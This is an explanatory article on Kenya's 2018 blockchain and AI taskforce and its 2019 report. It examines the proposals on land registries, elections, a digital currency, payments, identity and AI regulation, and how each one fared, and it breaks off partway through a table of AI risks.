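# Kenya's Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce (2018) and Its 2019 Report

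## What was the taskforce, and what was it asked to do?

Joe Mucheru, Kenya's minister for information and communications technology, appointed the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce on 28 February 2018 to plan how the country should use blockchain and artificial intelligence (AI) over the following fifteen years. Its members were technologists, business people and academics. Bitange Ndemo, a business professor who had once been the ministry's most senior civil servant, chaired the group. On 25 July 2019 he handed the minister a 123-page report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*. Its recommendations, which the newspaper Business Daily counted as twelve in *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* (2019), addressed problems as varied as corruption, public debt, land fraud and counterfeit medicine. The fullest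 published summary is in Nyabola's *Old Cracks, New Tech* (2021), a policy brief for a University of Oxford commission on AI and governance. She concluded that the taskforce paid much more attention to blockchain than to AI.

### The technologies

A distributed ledger is a record that several parties keep in identical copies and can change only by agreement. If the lands ministry, a county office and a bank each held a copy of one land register, and an official secretly changed an owner's name in one copy, that copy would no longer match the other two.

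A blockchain is a distributed ledger that stores its entries in a sequence of batches called blocks. Each block contains a short code computed from the contents of the previous block. If someone alters the record of a 2015 land sale, the code for that block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block. The forger then has to recompute every later block and get the other parties to accept the new version.

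In practice the taskforce's members did not distinguish between distributed ledgers and blockchain. John Walubengo, a computing lecturer who sat on the taskforce, described blockchain in his Nation column *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence* (2018) as a database whose records are "irreversibly transcribed upon consensus between multiple stakeholders". His description covers both the shared copies and the difficulty of altering them. In a second column, *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, he objected that a single ICT director, or a more junior technician, can decide what goes into and comes out of an ordinary government database. A shared ledger would force a corrupt official to find accomplices in other institutions. It would not establish that an entry was true, so a forged deed that every party accepted at the outset would be as hard to remove as a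 genuine one.

Walubengo's two columns define AI differently. In 2018 he defined it broadly, as any system that acts like a human by perceiving its surroundings and choosing among possible actions, and gave chess computers and self-driving cars as examples. After the report came out, he described it as training machines on data so that they find patterns and use them to predict or act, which is closer to what most engineers would now call machine learning. In his medical example, which fits both definitions, a program compares a patient's chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones and detects a disease that a radiologist missed. This could help rural areas where radiologists are scarce. Walubengo added that faulty data would produce faulty readings, some of them fatal, and proposed storing important datasets on a blockchain to keep them reliable. This link between AI and blockchain helps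 to explain why one taskforce covered both.

### Kenya in early 2018

Kenya was already known for the success of M-Pesa, a service of the telephone company Safaricom that let people send and receive money by mobile phone. Officials were much more wary of cryptocurrencies, the digital currencies such as bitcoin that run on blockchains. They had compared bitcoin to a pyramid scheme, and Safaricom, which was 35% state-owned, had shut bitcoin traders out of M-Pesa, according to a Quartz Africa article excerpted in NextBillion's *Kenya is finally softening its stance on blockchain technology* (2018). In January 2018 the governor of the Central Bank of Kenya, Patrick Njoroge, told would-be buyers to "be ready to lose all your money", as Kenyans.co.ke reported in *Bitange Ndemo Selected to Lead Blockchain Taskforce*. The Capital Markets Authority, which regulates the sale of shares and other investments,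 had also issued warnings.

Mucheru therefore had to present a blockchain taskforce without appearing to overrule the regulators. He said the regulators had urged caution but had not declared cryptocurrencies illegal, according to Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce*. He added that Kenya did not need to move first but should "definitely not" be "the last mover".

Nyabola wrote that many Kenyans greeted the taskforce with disbelief, because President Uhuru Kenyatta's administration had shown neither the ability to make technology work in politics nor much interest in doing so. Kenya's Supreme Court had annulled the presidential election of August 2017 after a dispute that was partly about the electronic transmission of results, and Kenyatta won the repeat vote that October. The taskforce's list of subjects nevertheless included elections from the start.

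Kenyatta had built his second term around the Big Four Agenda: food security, affordable housing, manufacturing and affordable healthcare. In a speech at Strathmore University in Nairobi on 27 February 2018, he argued that digital technology would serve all four. For farming, he mentioned better weather and crop information, tracking of counterfeit inputs and new ways to finance smallholders. He announced that the ICT ministry would set up a taskforce on blockchain and the internet of things (sensors and everyday devices that exchange data over a network), because "we cannot let these opportunities pass us by". CIO Africa's *Kenya to commission a taskforce on Blockchain and IoT* (2018) reported that the ministry began to act within 24 hours.

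The plan was older than the speech. Mucheru had confirmed in January that he intended to form a blockchain taskforce, and people were already applying to join, according to ITWeb's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce*. On 17 January, members of KICTANet, a mailing list for people working on Kenyan technology policy, were sharing a link to news of a "blockchain artificial intelligence taskforce" in the thread *Government going for blockchain technology* (2018). The President therefore seems to have lent his authority to a plan the ministry was already working on, although a government spokesman said at the handover in 2019 that the taskforce came from a presidential instruction.

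### The mandate

The taskforce's formal basis was Gazette Notice No. 2095, which the policy database Digital Policy Alert dates to 28 February 2018. It appeared in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, on 9 March. Baraka FM, a Kenyan radio station, quoted its central passage, in which Mucheru appointed the taskforce for the "exploration and analysis of upcoming digital technologies" that could transform the economy, and named four: distributed ledgers, AI, 5G wireless networks and the internet of things. Under distributed ledgers, the notice listed both blockchain and hashgraph, a rival design that links records in a web of cross-references instead of a single chain. This brief was wider than the taskforce's name implies, though 5G and the internet of things were a minor part of its work.

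Press coverage of the launch describes the members' tasks more clearly. According to Citizen Digital, they were to critically review blockchain's advantages and drawbacks, study how to build it into government services and job creation, and produce an implementation strategy with performance indicators and delivery dates. Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence* listed the fields to cover as financial inclusion, cybersecurity, land titling, elections, a single digital identity and other public services. Biashara Leo's *Bitange Ndemo To Lead Blockchain Taskforce* added two smaller tasks, which were to consider start-up hubs outside Nairobi and to explore an innovation fund or savings cooperative within twelve months.

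The taskforce's job also included law. "There are no laws today to do with that", Mucheru said of blockchain in CoinJournal's *Kenyan government forms blockchain taskforce*, and he hoped the taskforce would advise on how to handle it. He gave the trade in fake title deeds as an example of a problem the technology might fix, and wanted a "single source of truth" for deeds that anyone could check.

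According to most outlets, the taskforce had three months to recommend how the government could use the technologies over the next five years, though Baraka FM reported that only a progress report was due by then. Further milestones would follow in 2027 and 2032. Mucheru explained the five-year steps by saying that one year in ICT was almost equal to five in the real world. Citizen Digital quoted him as asking for blocks of four years, but the milestones fit the five-year version. Under either account of the deadline, three months was very little time for volunteers with other jobs to survey several technologies, six or more fields of government and the gaps in the law.

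### The chair and members

As the ministry's permanent secretary under President Mwai Kibaki, Ndemo had worked to connect East Africa to the rest of the world by undersea fibre-optic cable and had helped to launch Konza, a planned technology city. CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* credited him with helping to earn Kenya the nickname "Silicon Savannah". By 2018 he was a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Nairobi and sat on a blockchain expert panel of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to the Internet Society's profile *Bitange Ndemo*.

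The other members came mostly from business. Stephen Chege ran corporate affairs at Safaricom, a job that included dealing with regulators. Charity Wayua and Elizabeth Ondula were researchers at IBM's laboratory in Nairobi. Wayua's team advised the government on reforms for small businesses, and Ondula was working on using blockchain to secure networked devices. Fred Michuki managed a mobile finance company after a long career at Standard Chartered bank, and Lesley Mbogo led mobile applications at M-KOPA, which sells solar power. Juliana Rotich had co-founded Ushahidi, which makes crowdsourcing software. Walubengo was a university dean, and Michael Onyango had been ICT minister in the county government of Kisumu. John Gitau and Mahmoud Mohamed Noor were also on the original list.

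CIO Africa noted that nearly all the appointees had worked with the government in some way. But none of the eight members whose careers the magazine described came from the central bank, the electoral commission or the lands ministry, which would have to run most of what the taskforce might propose. Safaricom had two connections to the group, since The Conversation's profile *Bitange Ndemo* lists the chair as an adviser and board member to organisations including the company. Safaricom had an obvious interest in the national payment gateway that the taskforce later recommended, although a gateway shared with banks and rival services would not clearly have favoured M-Pesa.

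Press reports put the size of the taskforce at 10, 11 or 14, and the figures can be reconciled. Mucheru named ten members in February 2018, and counting the chair, Ndemo, makes eleven. The ministry's account of the handover, by Korir (2019), names thirteen people besides Ndemo. Ten are the original members, if "Lesley Chege" is a mistake for Lesley Mbogo. The other three are Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi. Including Ndemo, the total is fourteen, as Business Daily reported. Korir did not explain when or why the three joined.

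### Hearings, delay and handover

The taskforce began by asking the public for written submissions and offers to present by 13 April 2018, a deadline that BitcoinKE's *Kenya Blockchain Taskforce Memoranda / Presentations close on 13th April 2018* (2018) advertised to the cryptocurrency community. Kenya's Ministry of ICT (2018) scheduled hearings for 17 to 19 April at its own building and at the Nairobi offices of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Most of the presenters are listed as individuals, with a few companies among them, including Oracle and Huawei, and some spoke by video link. Onyango later said that the taskforce had "about 150 presentations" and that about 90 people eventually came, which probably means 150 proposals and 90 appearances. The presenters had volunteered, and many had a product or an idea to promote. When Mucheru received the report, he described its contents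 as "recommendations that have come from the industry".

The three months ended at the end of May 2018 without a published report. On 3 October the ministry's principal secretary, Jerome Ochieng', said that the taskforce had looked into changing laws and regulations to accommodate blockchain. Its findings were complete and the report was due before the end of the month, according to Techweez's *Connected Kenya 2018 summit to precede blockchain taskforce's technology report* (2018). In November, according to Kondo's *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (2018), Onyango told an audience at a university near Nairobi that a 192-page report was ready and that the taskforce had asked to meet Mucheru to hand it over.

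The appointment took eight months. At the beginning of April 2019 Ali Hussein, a consultant, asked on KICTANet whether anyone had seen the report and asked Ndemo for an update. Another subscriber listed six policy documents that were also awaiting action, including a draft ICT policy from 2016 and the data protection bill. After news that the ministry had met a private-sector lobby that week, Wamathai (2019) asked in the same thread, *Blockchain Taskforce Report*, why other groups had not been invited. When Mucheru finally accepted the report, he said, "I have been sued for not releasing the report", according to Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war*.

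The document he received on 25 July 2019, nearly seventeen months after the appointment, had 123 pages. Onyango's version had been 69 pages longer. The difference may come from layout, dropped appendices or real cuts, but coverage of the handover doesn't explain it. The ministry's description of the product also changed slightly. Mucheru had asked for a roadmap, while Korir wrote of "strategic recommendations on how to develop a roadmap", which suggests that much of the planning still had to be done.

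### Legal standing

The report was advisory. A minister's taskforce cannot make law, so each proposal needed a further decision by a ministry, a regulator or Parliament. To introduce electronic land titles, for example, the taskforce proposed amending the Land Registration Act and the Community Land Act. Mucheru's commitment was loosely worded. He told the ministry's reporter that the government would fully support the recommendations, and he told Techweez (2019) that officials would "examine and support them", which the site took to mean further scrutiny before any decision.

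He also promised that Kenyans would read the document and give their views, and that it would then go to Parliament for discussion. The ministry did publish the full text on its website, and BitcoinKE linked to it at the time of the launch. It is unclear whether the ministry ever gathered comments in an organised way, and there is no readily available record of a parliamentary debate. Mucheru had said at the handover that the great challenge now was to explain the technology to the political class.

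## What did the report want blockchain to do, and what came of it?

The taskforce presented blockchain mainly as a remedy for corruption. When the report came out, Mucheru called corruption "perhaps the biggest obstacle to our nation building endeavours", according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019). Most of the twelve recommendations applied blockchain to public records, each to a different set. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* quotes the recommendations at greatest length.

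### The argument about corruption

Walubengo set out the reasoning most clearly. In his 2018 Nation column, he argued that many public systems concentrate trust and control in one party, which creates a "single point of 'trust' failure". His examples were finance, lands, customs, insurance, the stock market and elections. If that party is dishonest, nobody else holds a record that could prove it. In his 2019 Nation column, he described an alternative in which several institutions would each run their own system, with the rules for accepting an entry written into all of them so that no single official could waive them.

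*Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (Ogundeji, 2019) reported that the taskforce expected two further benefits. Removing intermediaries and red tape would leave officials with fewer decisions they could take bribes for, and the permanent record of transactions would help auditors and police. The taskforce concluded that government records should move to distributed ledgers. It cited Spain, Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as countries that had used blockchain and AI successfully against corruption, though Business Daily reported no measurements from them.

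The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A government can divide control of a record without a blockchain, for instance by requiring two agencies to approve each change. If it adopts a blockchain but runs every copy itself, control remains undivided. Peter Dole, whose company Land LayBy ran a blockchain listing of land, told Ogundeji that he saw "an element of centralisation" in the report and wanted decentralisation "right from the word go". Dole had a product to promote, but his concern was valid, because keeping five copies of a record gives no protection against an ICT director who administers all the servers that hold them.

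### Testing the argument on a forged title

Suppose a fraudster bribes a registry official to record him as the owner of a widow's plot. How much a ledger would help her depends on when the fraud happens.

A ledger would expose an official who altered an old entry in the registry's copy, which is the case Walubengo had in mind. A cleverer official would instead add a new entry, recording a sale supported by a forged signature. The software can check that the official has permission to register sales, but not whether the widow agreed to this one. The registry could give her a secret digital key and require it for every sale. But people lose keys, and whoever can issue replacements can issue one to the fraudster.

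The forgery may also predate the ledger. The taskforce wanted to begin by automating all land records in the country. When a paper file holds two deeds for the same plot, somebody has to decide which is genuine before loading it, and a corrupt clerk can still choose the forgery. If a court later rules for the widow, some office must have the authority to add an entry that overrides the forged one, so everyone again has to trust a single party.

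The best reply is that a blockchain would make later tampering visible. Even an override would leave a dated entry, with the official's credentials, in the bank's and the county's copies. A lender could see that a plot had changed hands three times in a month. If the institutions actually examine each sale before accepting it, a fraudster would also have to bribe more people. These safeguards would deter officials who depend on leaving no trace, but they fall far short of eliminating corruption because they would do little to stop officials who expect no punishment.

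Walubengo's proposal to store AI datasets on a blockchain has the same limit. A hospital could prove that nobody had altered its chest X-rays since it stored them, but not that the radiologist had labelled them correctly or that the patients resembled those in rural clinics. The taskforce's Kenyan example of blockchain and AI working together was Twiga Foods, a start-up that supplies farm produce to small retailers. According to Nyabola's summary of the report, Twiga used them to track goods and to produce credit information on customers who could not otherwise borrow. She found little public information about how its AI worked.

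### Elections

The taskforce wanted the electoral commission to use blockchain first in elections for county assemblies, the legislatures of Kenya's 47 counties. Once the public had gained confidence in the system, the commission would use it to tally presidential votes. According to Korir, Ndemo said at the handover that the technologies would improve trust in voting and eliminate disputes between rival political groups.

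The taskforce cited Sierra Leone as proof that this could work, writing that it had been the first country to tally a presidential election with blockchain, "alongside the normal process". But according to The Next Web, the country's electoral commission had already denied this on 18 March 2018, quoting its chair, Mohamed Conteh, as saying that it had not used blockchain "in any part of the electoral process".

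The story that Sierra Leone had held a blockchain election came from Agora, a Swiss blockchain organisation. Quartz, whose earlier coverage had helped spread the claim, later explained that the electoral commission had accredited Agora as an independent observer and that Agora used this position to test its technology. New America's *Sierra Leone Did Not Hold the World's First 'Blockchain Election'* adds that Agora had registered as an observer in only one district. Officials counted paper ballots by hand and sent them to district officers for final counting. The commission tallied the votes in a digital database it had used since 2012, according to Blockchange's *Seeking Ways to Prevent Electoral Fraud Using Blockchain in Sierra Leone*.

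The taskforce's version is more accurate than the headlines of March 2018 because it includes the words "alongside the normal process". But an observer, not Sierra Leone, ran the test. The denial appeared less than three weeks after Mucheru appointed the taskforce and sixteen months before it handed over its report, so the taskforce had plenty of time to correct the passage. The error matters because the taskforce used Sierra Leone to show that blockchain could tally a national vote, and an observer's parallel record of part of a hand count shows much less than that.

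A ledger would also have left some of Kenya's own problems unsolved. Nyabola wrote that in the 2017 election the mobile networks the process relied on were unavailable and there were no alternatives. Sending results to a blockchain would have required a network too. A ledger would have made it harder to change results secretly once they had arrived, but publishing them can give much of the same protection. In August 2022 the electoral commission did not try blockchain in the county assembly elections, the taskforce's suggested starting point, but it did put images of polling-station result forms on a public website, and news organisations added up the figures themselves. The losing presidential candidate still went to the Supreme Court, which upheld the result. Ndemo's hope that better records would eliminate disputes therefore looks too optimistic, whatever technology is used to keep them.

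### A digital currency

The taskforce also recommended a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money issued and backed by the central bank, as banknotes are. An abridged version of the report described a currency with a fixed face value that everyone could use and that would be legal tender for all public and private payments, according to Citizen Digital's *Blockchain taskforce mulls regulated digital currency*. Walubengo's 2019 column described a more limited system, in which the central bank would exchange digital tokens with retail banks. Ordinary Kenyans might hardly notice that system, whereas the currency described in the abridged report could replace their cash.

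Ndemo favoured the full version because digital cash was traceable. He told Citizen Digital that a record would show that "Ndemo paid so and so", which would help against corruption. He thought Kenya might eventually stop printing cash. CGTN Africa's *Task force report recommends use of cryptocurrency in Kenya* reported that the taskforce wanted to link the currency to each person's digital identity. That link would make bribes easier to trace, along with every lawful purchase or political donation. People could still pay bribes in cash while it remained available.

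Mucheru teased the central bank's governor, Patrick Njoroge, that he could become the world's first "digital currency" governor. Njoroge had said a week earlier that the bank was "miles away" from accepting cryptocurrency as legal tender. A state currency with a fixed value would avoid bitcoin's price swings, but the bank was in no hurry to create one. In February 2022 the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued a discussion paper on the idea and invited comments until 20 May. It published the results a year later, noting that most respondents had confused a central bank currency with crypto assets. In June 2023 it concluded that a digital currency "may not be a compelling priority in the short to medium term" and that such currencies were losing their appeal worldwide. The Human Rights Foundation's *Kenya CBDC Tracker* still listed this as the bank's position in April 2026.

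Many central banks were studying digital currencies by 2022, and Kenya's presented its paper as part of its own work on innovation. The taskforce may still have made the subject more respectable in Nairobi.

### Coins for infrastructure and jobs

The taskforce wanted rules that would let citizens raise money through initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which an issuer sells newly created digital tokens to the public. Small companies could use ICOs to expand abroad. In its most unusual proposal, the taskforce urged the government to "pilot this promising concept" with a coin that would pay for infrastructure or tackle unemployment. Money from local buyers would reduce the government's need for foreign loans.

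Whether this would reduce debt depends on what the buyer gets. If the government promises to repay the price of a road coin with interest, the coin is a bond and the debt remains. The government could instead offer a share of the road's tolls, which would avoid a fixed debt but give up future revenue. If it offers neither, buyers have to hope that someone else will pay more for the coin later. The taskforce wrote that the "utility of local resources" would underpin the tokens, a phrase that leaves open which of these it meant. A coin for unemployment is harder to understand, because a jobs programme usually earns no revenue to share with buyers.

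Kenya later passed a law on digital assets, the *Virtual Asset Service Providers Act* (2025), which took effect on 4 November 2025. Its rules on token sales are stricter than the taskforce's language about citizens raising funds might suggest. An issuer must apply to a regulator and receive a written notice of no objection, and individuals may not issue or promote an offering at all. The Act's definition of a virtual asset excludes securities, so a coin that paid investors a share of road tolls might fall under older investment law instead.

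Detailed regulations followed in July 2026. According to Oraro's *Virtual Asset Service Providers Regulations, 2026*, they put ICO providers under the Capital Markets Authority, and digital wallets, payment processors and issuers of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) under the central bank. Existing firms had until 4 November 2026 to comply. Nine days later, the two regulators announced that the regulations were in operation, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Crypto Firms in Kenya Now Need a CBK and CMA License*. A company that operates without a licence can be fined up to KSh 25 million. But on 30 November, Stone (2026) found in *Kenya's Crypto License Deadline Passed With No Register Yet* that neither regulator had published a list of licensed firms, so customers could not check whether the firm they used was legal.

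The Virtual Assets Service Providers Act 2025 is the closest that Kenyan law has come to the report's "digital asset framework". The resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced the Act, because their purposes differ. The taskforce wanted a new source of public and private finance. The Act is a licensing law, and the Central Bank of Kenya's *Public Notice on the Virtual Assets Service Providers Act 2025* stressed firms' duties to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

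### A national payment gateway

For financial inclusion, the taskforce drew on India's example and proposed a National Payment Gateway, which the state and private companies would build together. All digital payments would pass through it, so that banks, cash machines and mobile money services would work with one another. The taskforce expected this to make payments cheaper and start a move away from cash. The gateway didn't need blockchain, although BitcoinKE described it as "leveraging blockchain". Payment companies can connect their systems through an ordinary central switch if they agree on common rules and fees, though reaching that agreement is usually harder than connecting the systems.

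Kenya already had part of such a system in Pesalink, which began moving money between accounts at different institutions in 2017, before the taskforce existed. By December 2026 it connected more than 200 banks, savings cooperatives, financial technology firms and other providers, according to allAfrica's *Pesalink Pushes Banks to Open Up Payment Systems* (2026). Its chief executive, Gituku Kirika, was still asking the industry to abandon "closed ecosystems". Cost also remained an obstacle. In February 2026 Pesalink introduced a tariff under which transfers of up to KSh 1,000 are free and larger ones cost a flat KSh 20. Two institutions offered it at first, and 32 did by December.

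The central bank has meanwhile pursued its own plan. In February 2024 it formed a working group with banks and payment companies to design an instant payment system for the whole financial industry, according to Capital Business' *CBK to roll out fast payment system for financial inclusion* (2024). In September 2026 a draft law proposed that providers use systems compatible with their competitors'. It would also set minimum capital of KSh 10 million for payment gateways, according to allAfrica's *Bill Proposes Sh250mn Minimum Capital for E-Money Issuers* (2026). That suggests several licensed gateways rather than one national one. Public consultation ran until 9 October, and the law would replace an Act in force since 2014, according to Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026).

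Payments reform has therefore moved towards the taskforce's goal by a different route. Pesalink predates the taskforce and the later plans are the central bank's, so the taskforce seems to have supported an idea that others shared rather than originated it.

### Land, farm subsidies and medicines

Ndemo argued that a blockchain land registry would make it easier for citizens to prove ownership and to borrow against their land. BitcoinKE's list of the report's recommendations also included "tokenizing" land, which means representing a plot, or a share in one, with a digital token that people can trade.

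Other proposals would have used ledgers to track physical goods. Farmers would receive subsidies for fertiliser and other supplies through "a Blockchain controlled Agri-token" tied to their citizen identity. Patients could trace a medicine back through its supply chain, and a similar system would track manufactured goods. The taskforce also proposed using blockchain to match home buyers with sellers and make housing allocation more transparent. Ndemo said Umoja, a Nairobi estate, was meant for the poor but ended up with richer buyers, who rented it back to them.

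All of these have the same problem as the forged deed, because somebody has to connect the digital entry to a real person or object, and that connection can be false.

| Proposal | What a ledger could show | What somebody would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidy tokens | Which registered farmer spent a token, and where | That the farmer exists and the bag contains fertiliser |
| Medicine tracing | A packet's recorded route, and whether its code has turned up twice | That nobody has refilled a genuine packet with a fake drug |
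| Housing allocation | Who received each house, and any registered resale | That the buyer qualifies and is not acting for someone richer |

Medicine tracing has the strongest case of the three. Manufacturers, importers and pharmacies are separate businesses with reasons to distrust one another, and a shared record would expose a counterfeiter who copied one genuine code onto thousands of packets. In a subsidy programme, only the government pays, and it could keep the same information in an ordinary database and let auditors inspect it.

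Nyabola found in May 2021 that the government had begun none of these schemes on the taskforce's recommendation. The government did launch Ardhisasa, an online platform for land searches and transactions, in April 2021, beginning in Nairobi. This resembles the automation the taskforce wanted as a first step, but the lands ministry had been working on digital records for years. Digitising the records also does not by itself mean that any institution outside the ministry holds an independent copy, which was the point of using a ledger.

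### Huduma Namba

The proposal that came closest to being carried out was a "single source of truth" for all government documents and services. It would rely on a digital currency and on Huduma Namba, the single identity number. Ndemo complained to Citizen Digital that a Kenyan's birth certificate might have no connection to the same person's identity card or passport. He said a trusted identity would stop anyone from tampering with a benefit, such as a house, once the government had granted it.

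This proposal fits poorly with the argument about corruption. Walubengo had warned against systems that put trust and control in one place, and Huduma Namba relied on a single national identity database. A common record would make it easier to notice that two agencies held different birth dates for the same person, but it would also let one mistake or dishonest official affect that person's access to every service. A ledger could reduce that risk only if bodies outside the government's control helped to run it.

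Nyabola described the identity database as the only recommendation that the government had begun to carry out by May 2021. But the taskforce seems to have endorsed a scheme that the government already wanted. Mucheru had put a single digital identity on the taskforce's list of subjects at the start, and Nyabola traced the project to decades of attempts to reform Kenya's identity system. The government announced the collection of data for Huduma Namba in February 2019, five months before the handover of the report. The taskforce had told officials in late 2018 that its findings were ready, so it may have had some influence on that announcement.

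The scheme required fingerprints or other biometric data from every resident over the age of six, and officials threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued. The old identity system already discriminated against them, and they feared that the new one would do the same. In January 2020 the High Court barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates, and allowed the project to continue only if the government first adopted comprehensive rules for it. In October 2021 the court stopped the distribution of Huduma cards because the government had not assessed the risks to personal data as the Data Protection Act 2019 required.

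President William Ruto, who took office in 2022, abandoned the name and introduced a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. It too was meant to give each person one number for life, starting at birth. The High Court suspended it that December after another legal challenge, and lifted the suspension in February 2024.

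## What did the report say about the uses, risks and regulation of AI?

AI took up a small part of the report. Nyabola's summary and Akello's *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya* (2022), a brief for the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, cite AI uses, Kenyan examples and risks, all from pages 39 to 46 of the 123-page document. The regulatory proposals come later and mostly cover AI and blockchain together.

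### Benefits and proposed uses

The taskforce saw three benefits in AI: data analytics, more efficient decisions and prediction. With malaria drugs, for example, analytics would show which clinics ran out last year, and prediction would estimate which will run out next month. Decisions would be more efficient because the government could send drugs without waiting weeks for an official to compile the figures. According to Nyabola, the taskforce assumed that enough data would improve the government's decisions. But better forecasts of shortages would help little if a ministry had no money for drugs.

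The taskforce proposed uses for each part of the Big Four Agenda. In health, AI would speed up triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and bring specialists closer to patients. In farming, it would analyse large weather datasets to predict droughts and pest attacks. Factories would use it to anticipate machine failures and reduce waste. In housing, it would improve search tools for landlords, tenants and buyers, and help value property. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* mentions other uses, such as tracing unsafe food, training farmers and spotting signs of financial fraud. Ndemo told ITWeb Africa that AI could improve learning through personalised virtual lessons.

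Among the uses of AI, health had the best evidence. Kenya has few pathologists, and in 2019 the University of Helsinki and Kenya's Kinondo Health Centre began testing a program that examines cervical smears for abnormal cells. According to Nyabola, the researchers later reported accuracy close to that of highly trained experts. Housing had the weakest case, because a better search tool does not add homes and, if cheap homes are scarce, mainly changes who finds them first.

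Predictions can also go out of date. Nyabola discusses a study by Balzer and colleagues in which machine learning got better at identifying people in rural Kenya and Uganda at high risk of HIV. She objects that a category such as "young woman" reflects who is at risk now, and that the groups at risk have changed before. Retraining the program on new data would address much of her objection, but someone would have to keep paying to collect the data.

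### Twiga Foods and M-Shule

Both of the taskforce's Kenyan examples were start-ups. Twiga Foods, founded in 2014, ran a cashless ordering platform that let farmers bring produce to market only when there was demand for it. By the time Nyabola wrote in May 2021, the company had a partnership with Safaricom and a $30 million loan from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. Its use of AI was still at an early stage.

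M-Shule, founded in 2016, taught school pupils by mobile phone. Its software continuously assessed each pupil and adjusted the lessons, so a child who kept getting fractions wrong would receive easier lessons. A 2018 pilot in 15 schools went well, but pandemic school closures and a review of the national curriculum then slowed the roll-out. In the meantime, M-Shule sent pupils health and safety information. By 2022 Akello was describing it as a text-message platform that organisations used for teaching and evaluation, which suggests a wider business than tutoring. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (Tapo, Traoré and colleagues, 2024) still listed it among the continent's AI companies.

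Nyabola thought the choice of two local firms supported the taskforce's argument that Kenya was nearly ready for AI and needed only an enabling policy. M-Shule's experience doesn't fit that argument well, because closed schools and an unsettled curriculum held the firm back, and a more permissive AI policy would not have changed either.

### The four risks

The first risk was mass unemployment, especially in the civil service. Akello cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 52% of jobs in Kenya were susceptible to automation, although that figure does not predict how many employers would replace people. In the civil service, the risk is hard to separate from the promised efficiency, because if a ministry can issue permits with half as many clerks, the other half will need new work.

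The taskforce also warned that AI would expand the state's ability to watch citizens and collect data on them. In Nairobi, the Chinese company Huawei had already connected 1,800 cameras as part of a policing system that served 195 stations. Akello found no proof that the system had reduced crime.

Another risk was unethical AI, which included programs with built-in bias and programs trained on bad data. The last risk was weaponisation, which according to Nyabola meant both cyberattacks and physical weapons such as drones. Akello gives a shorter list that leaves out bias, and describes weaponisation as the violation of human rights.

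The taskforce said that because Kenyan data was scarce, many available systems had learned from countries unlike Kenya and could fail or do harm in Kenya. For example, a program that learned to value houses in cities with street addresses and recorded sale prices would still produce a figure in a Nairobi settlement with neither, but would have little information to base it on. In a real example from social media, a working group cited by Akello found that global moderation standards did not reflect how hate speech appears in Kenya. Much of the hate speech from the 2017 election stayed online even after people reported it.

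The taskforce called for more local research. In January 2022 Akello found no government-funded AI research projects in the country, although Microsoft and IBM were running research centres in Nairobi. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University, reports in *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* that Kenyan developers often still build on foreign tools and datasets because they lack good local ones.

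### The regulatory proposals

The taskforce wanted regulation to balance the protection of citizens with private innovation, according to South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain*. Its practical proposals tended to favour innovation. It proposed that the government begin with regulatory sandboxes, raise money through partnerships with private companies, extend the fibre-optic network, and educate the public about the technologies and their implications.

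A standing group of experts, or "brain trust", would advise the ministry. Nyabola wrote that it would anticipate developments in AI abroad and prepare Kenya for them, while ITWeb Africa reported that it would "manage" all the emerging technologies. A panel of volunteers could do what Nyabola described, but managing the technologies would require legal powers and a budget.

The taskforce also asked the government to put the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 into operation, with a national coordination committee and regular enforcement. This needed no new law, unlike most of the taskforce's proposals.

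### How a sandbox could test a credit-scoring app

A sandbox lets a firm try a product on real customers while a regulator supervises it and relaxes some rules. BitcoinKE lists the Capital Markets Authority's sandbox among the projects featured in the report. But *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox* (Kamau, 2026) reports that people at a Nairobi meeting were still urging the government to set one up for AI in 2026.

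Some apps lend to people who have no property to offer as security. Akello describes how these apps collect information from a borrower's phone, including contacts, text messages and the other apps installed. A machine learning program uses this information to estimate how likely the borrower is to default.

A regulator might admit the app for six months, with up to 2,000 borrowers and loans of up to KSh 5,000. It could waive a licensing requirement for that period but keep the rules on consent. The firm would declare in advance which phone data it used and how many defaults it expected. Each month it would report its decisions and repayments, broken down by sex and county.

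Suppose the app refuses 30% of men and 50% of women. Its scores might be unfair, or the women who applied might have been more likely to default. The firm can't tell from its own records, because they don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. The regulator could therefore require it to make small loans to a random sample of those people. If 90% of the women in that sample repaid and only 70% of the men did, the app had been underrating women. Akello suggests this could happen because women have less access to phones and the internet, and so leave less browsing history for the app to score.

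The regulator could then license the app, close it, or make the firm stop using browsing history and repeat the test. More Kenyan data would not have prevented this bias, because the data was already Kenyan.

Firms have a reason to join a regulatory sandbox only if an existing rule restricts them. Speakers at an August 2019 forum on the report described the regulation of digital loan apps as a grey area, according to Nation's *Go for blockchain and AI, forum urges Kenyan firms*. A lender that could already operate with little supervision had no reason to volunteer for more. Kenya would have had to require licences before the apps that most needed testing would join.

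### Which risks had a remedy?

According to Akello, the taskforce recommended that the government write policies to protect human rights, analyse the risks of AI and put measures in place against them. This recommendation covers every risk in principle but leaves the choice of measures for later. The more specific proposals address some risks more fully than others.

| Risk | Closest specific proposal | What it leaves open |
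|---|---|---|
| Job losses | None; public education was about understanding the technologies | Retraining or new posts for civil servants |
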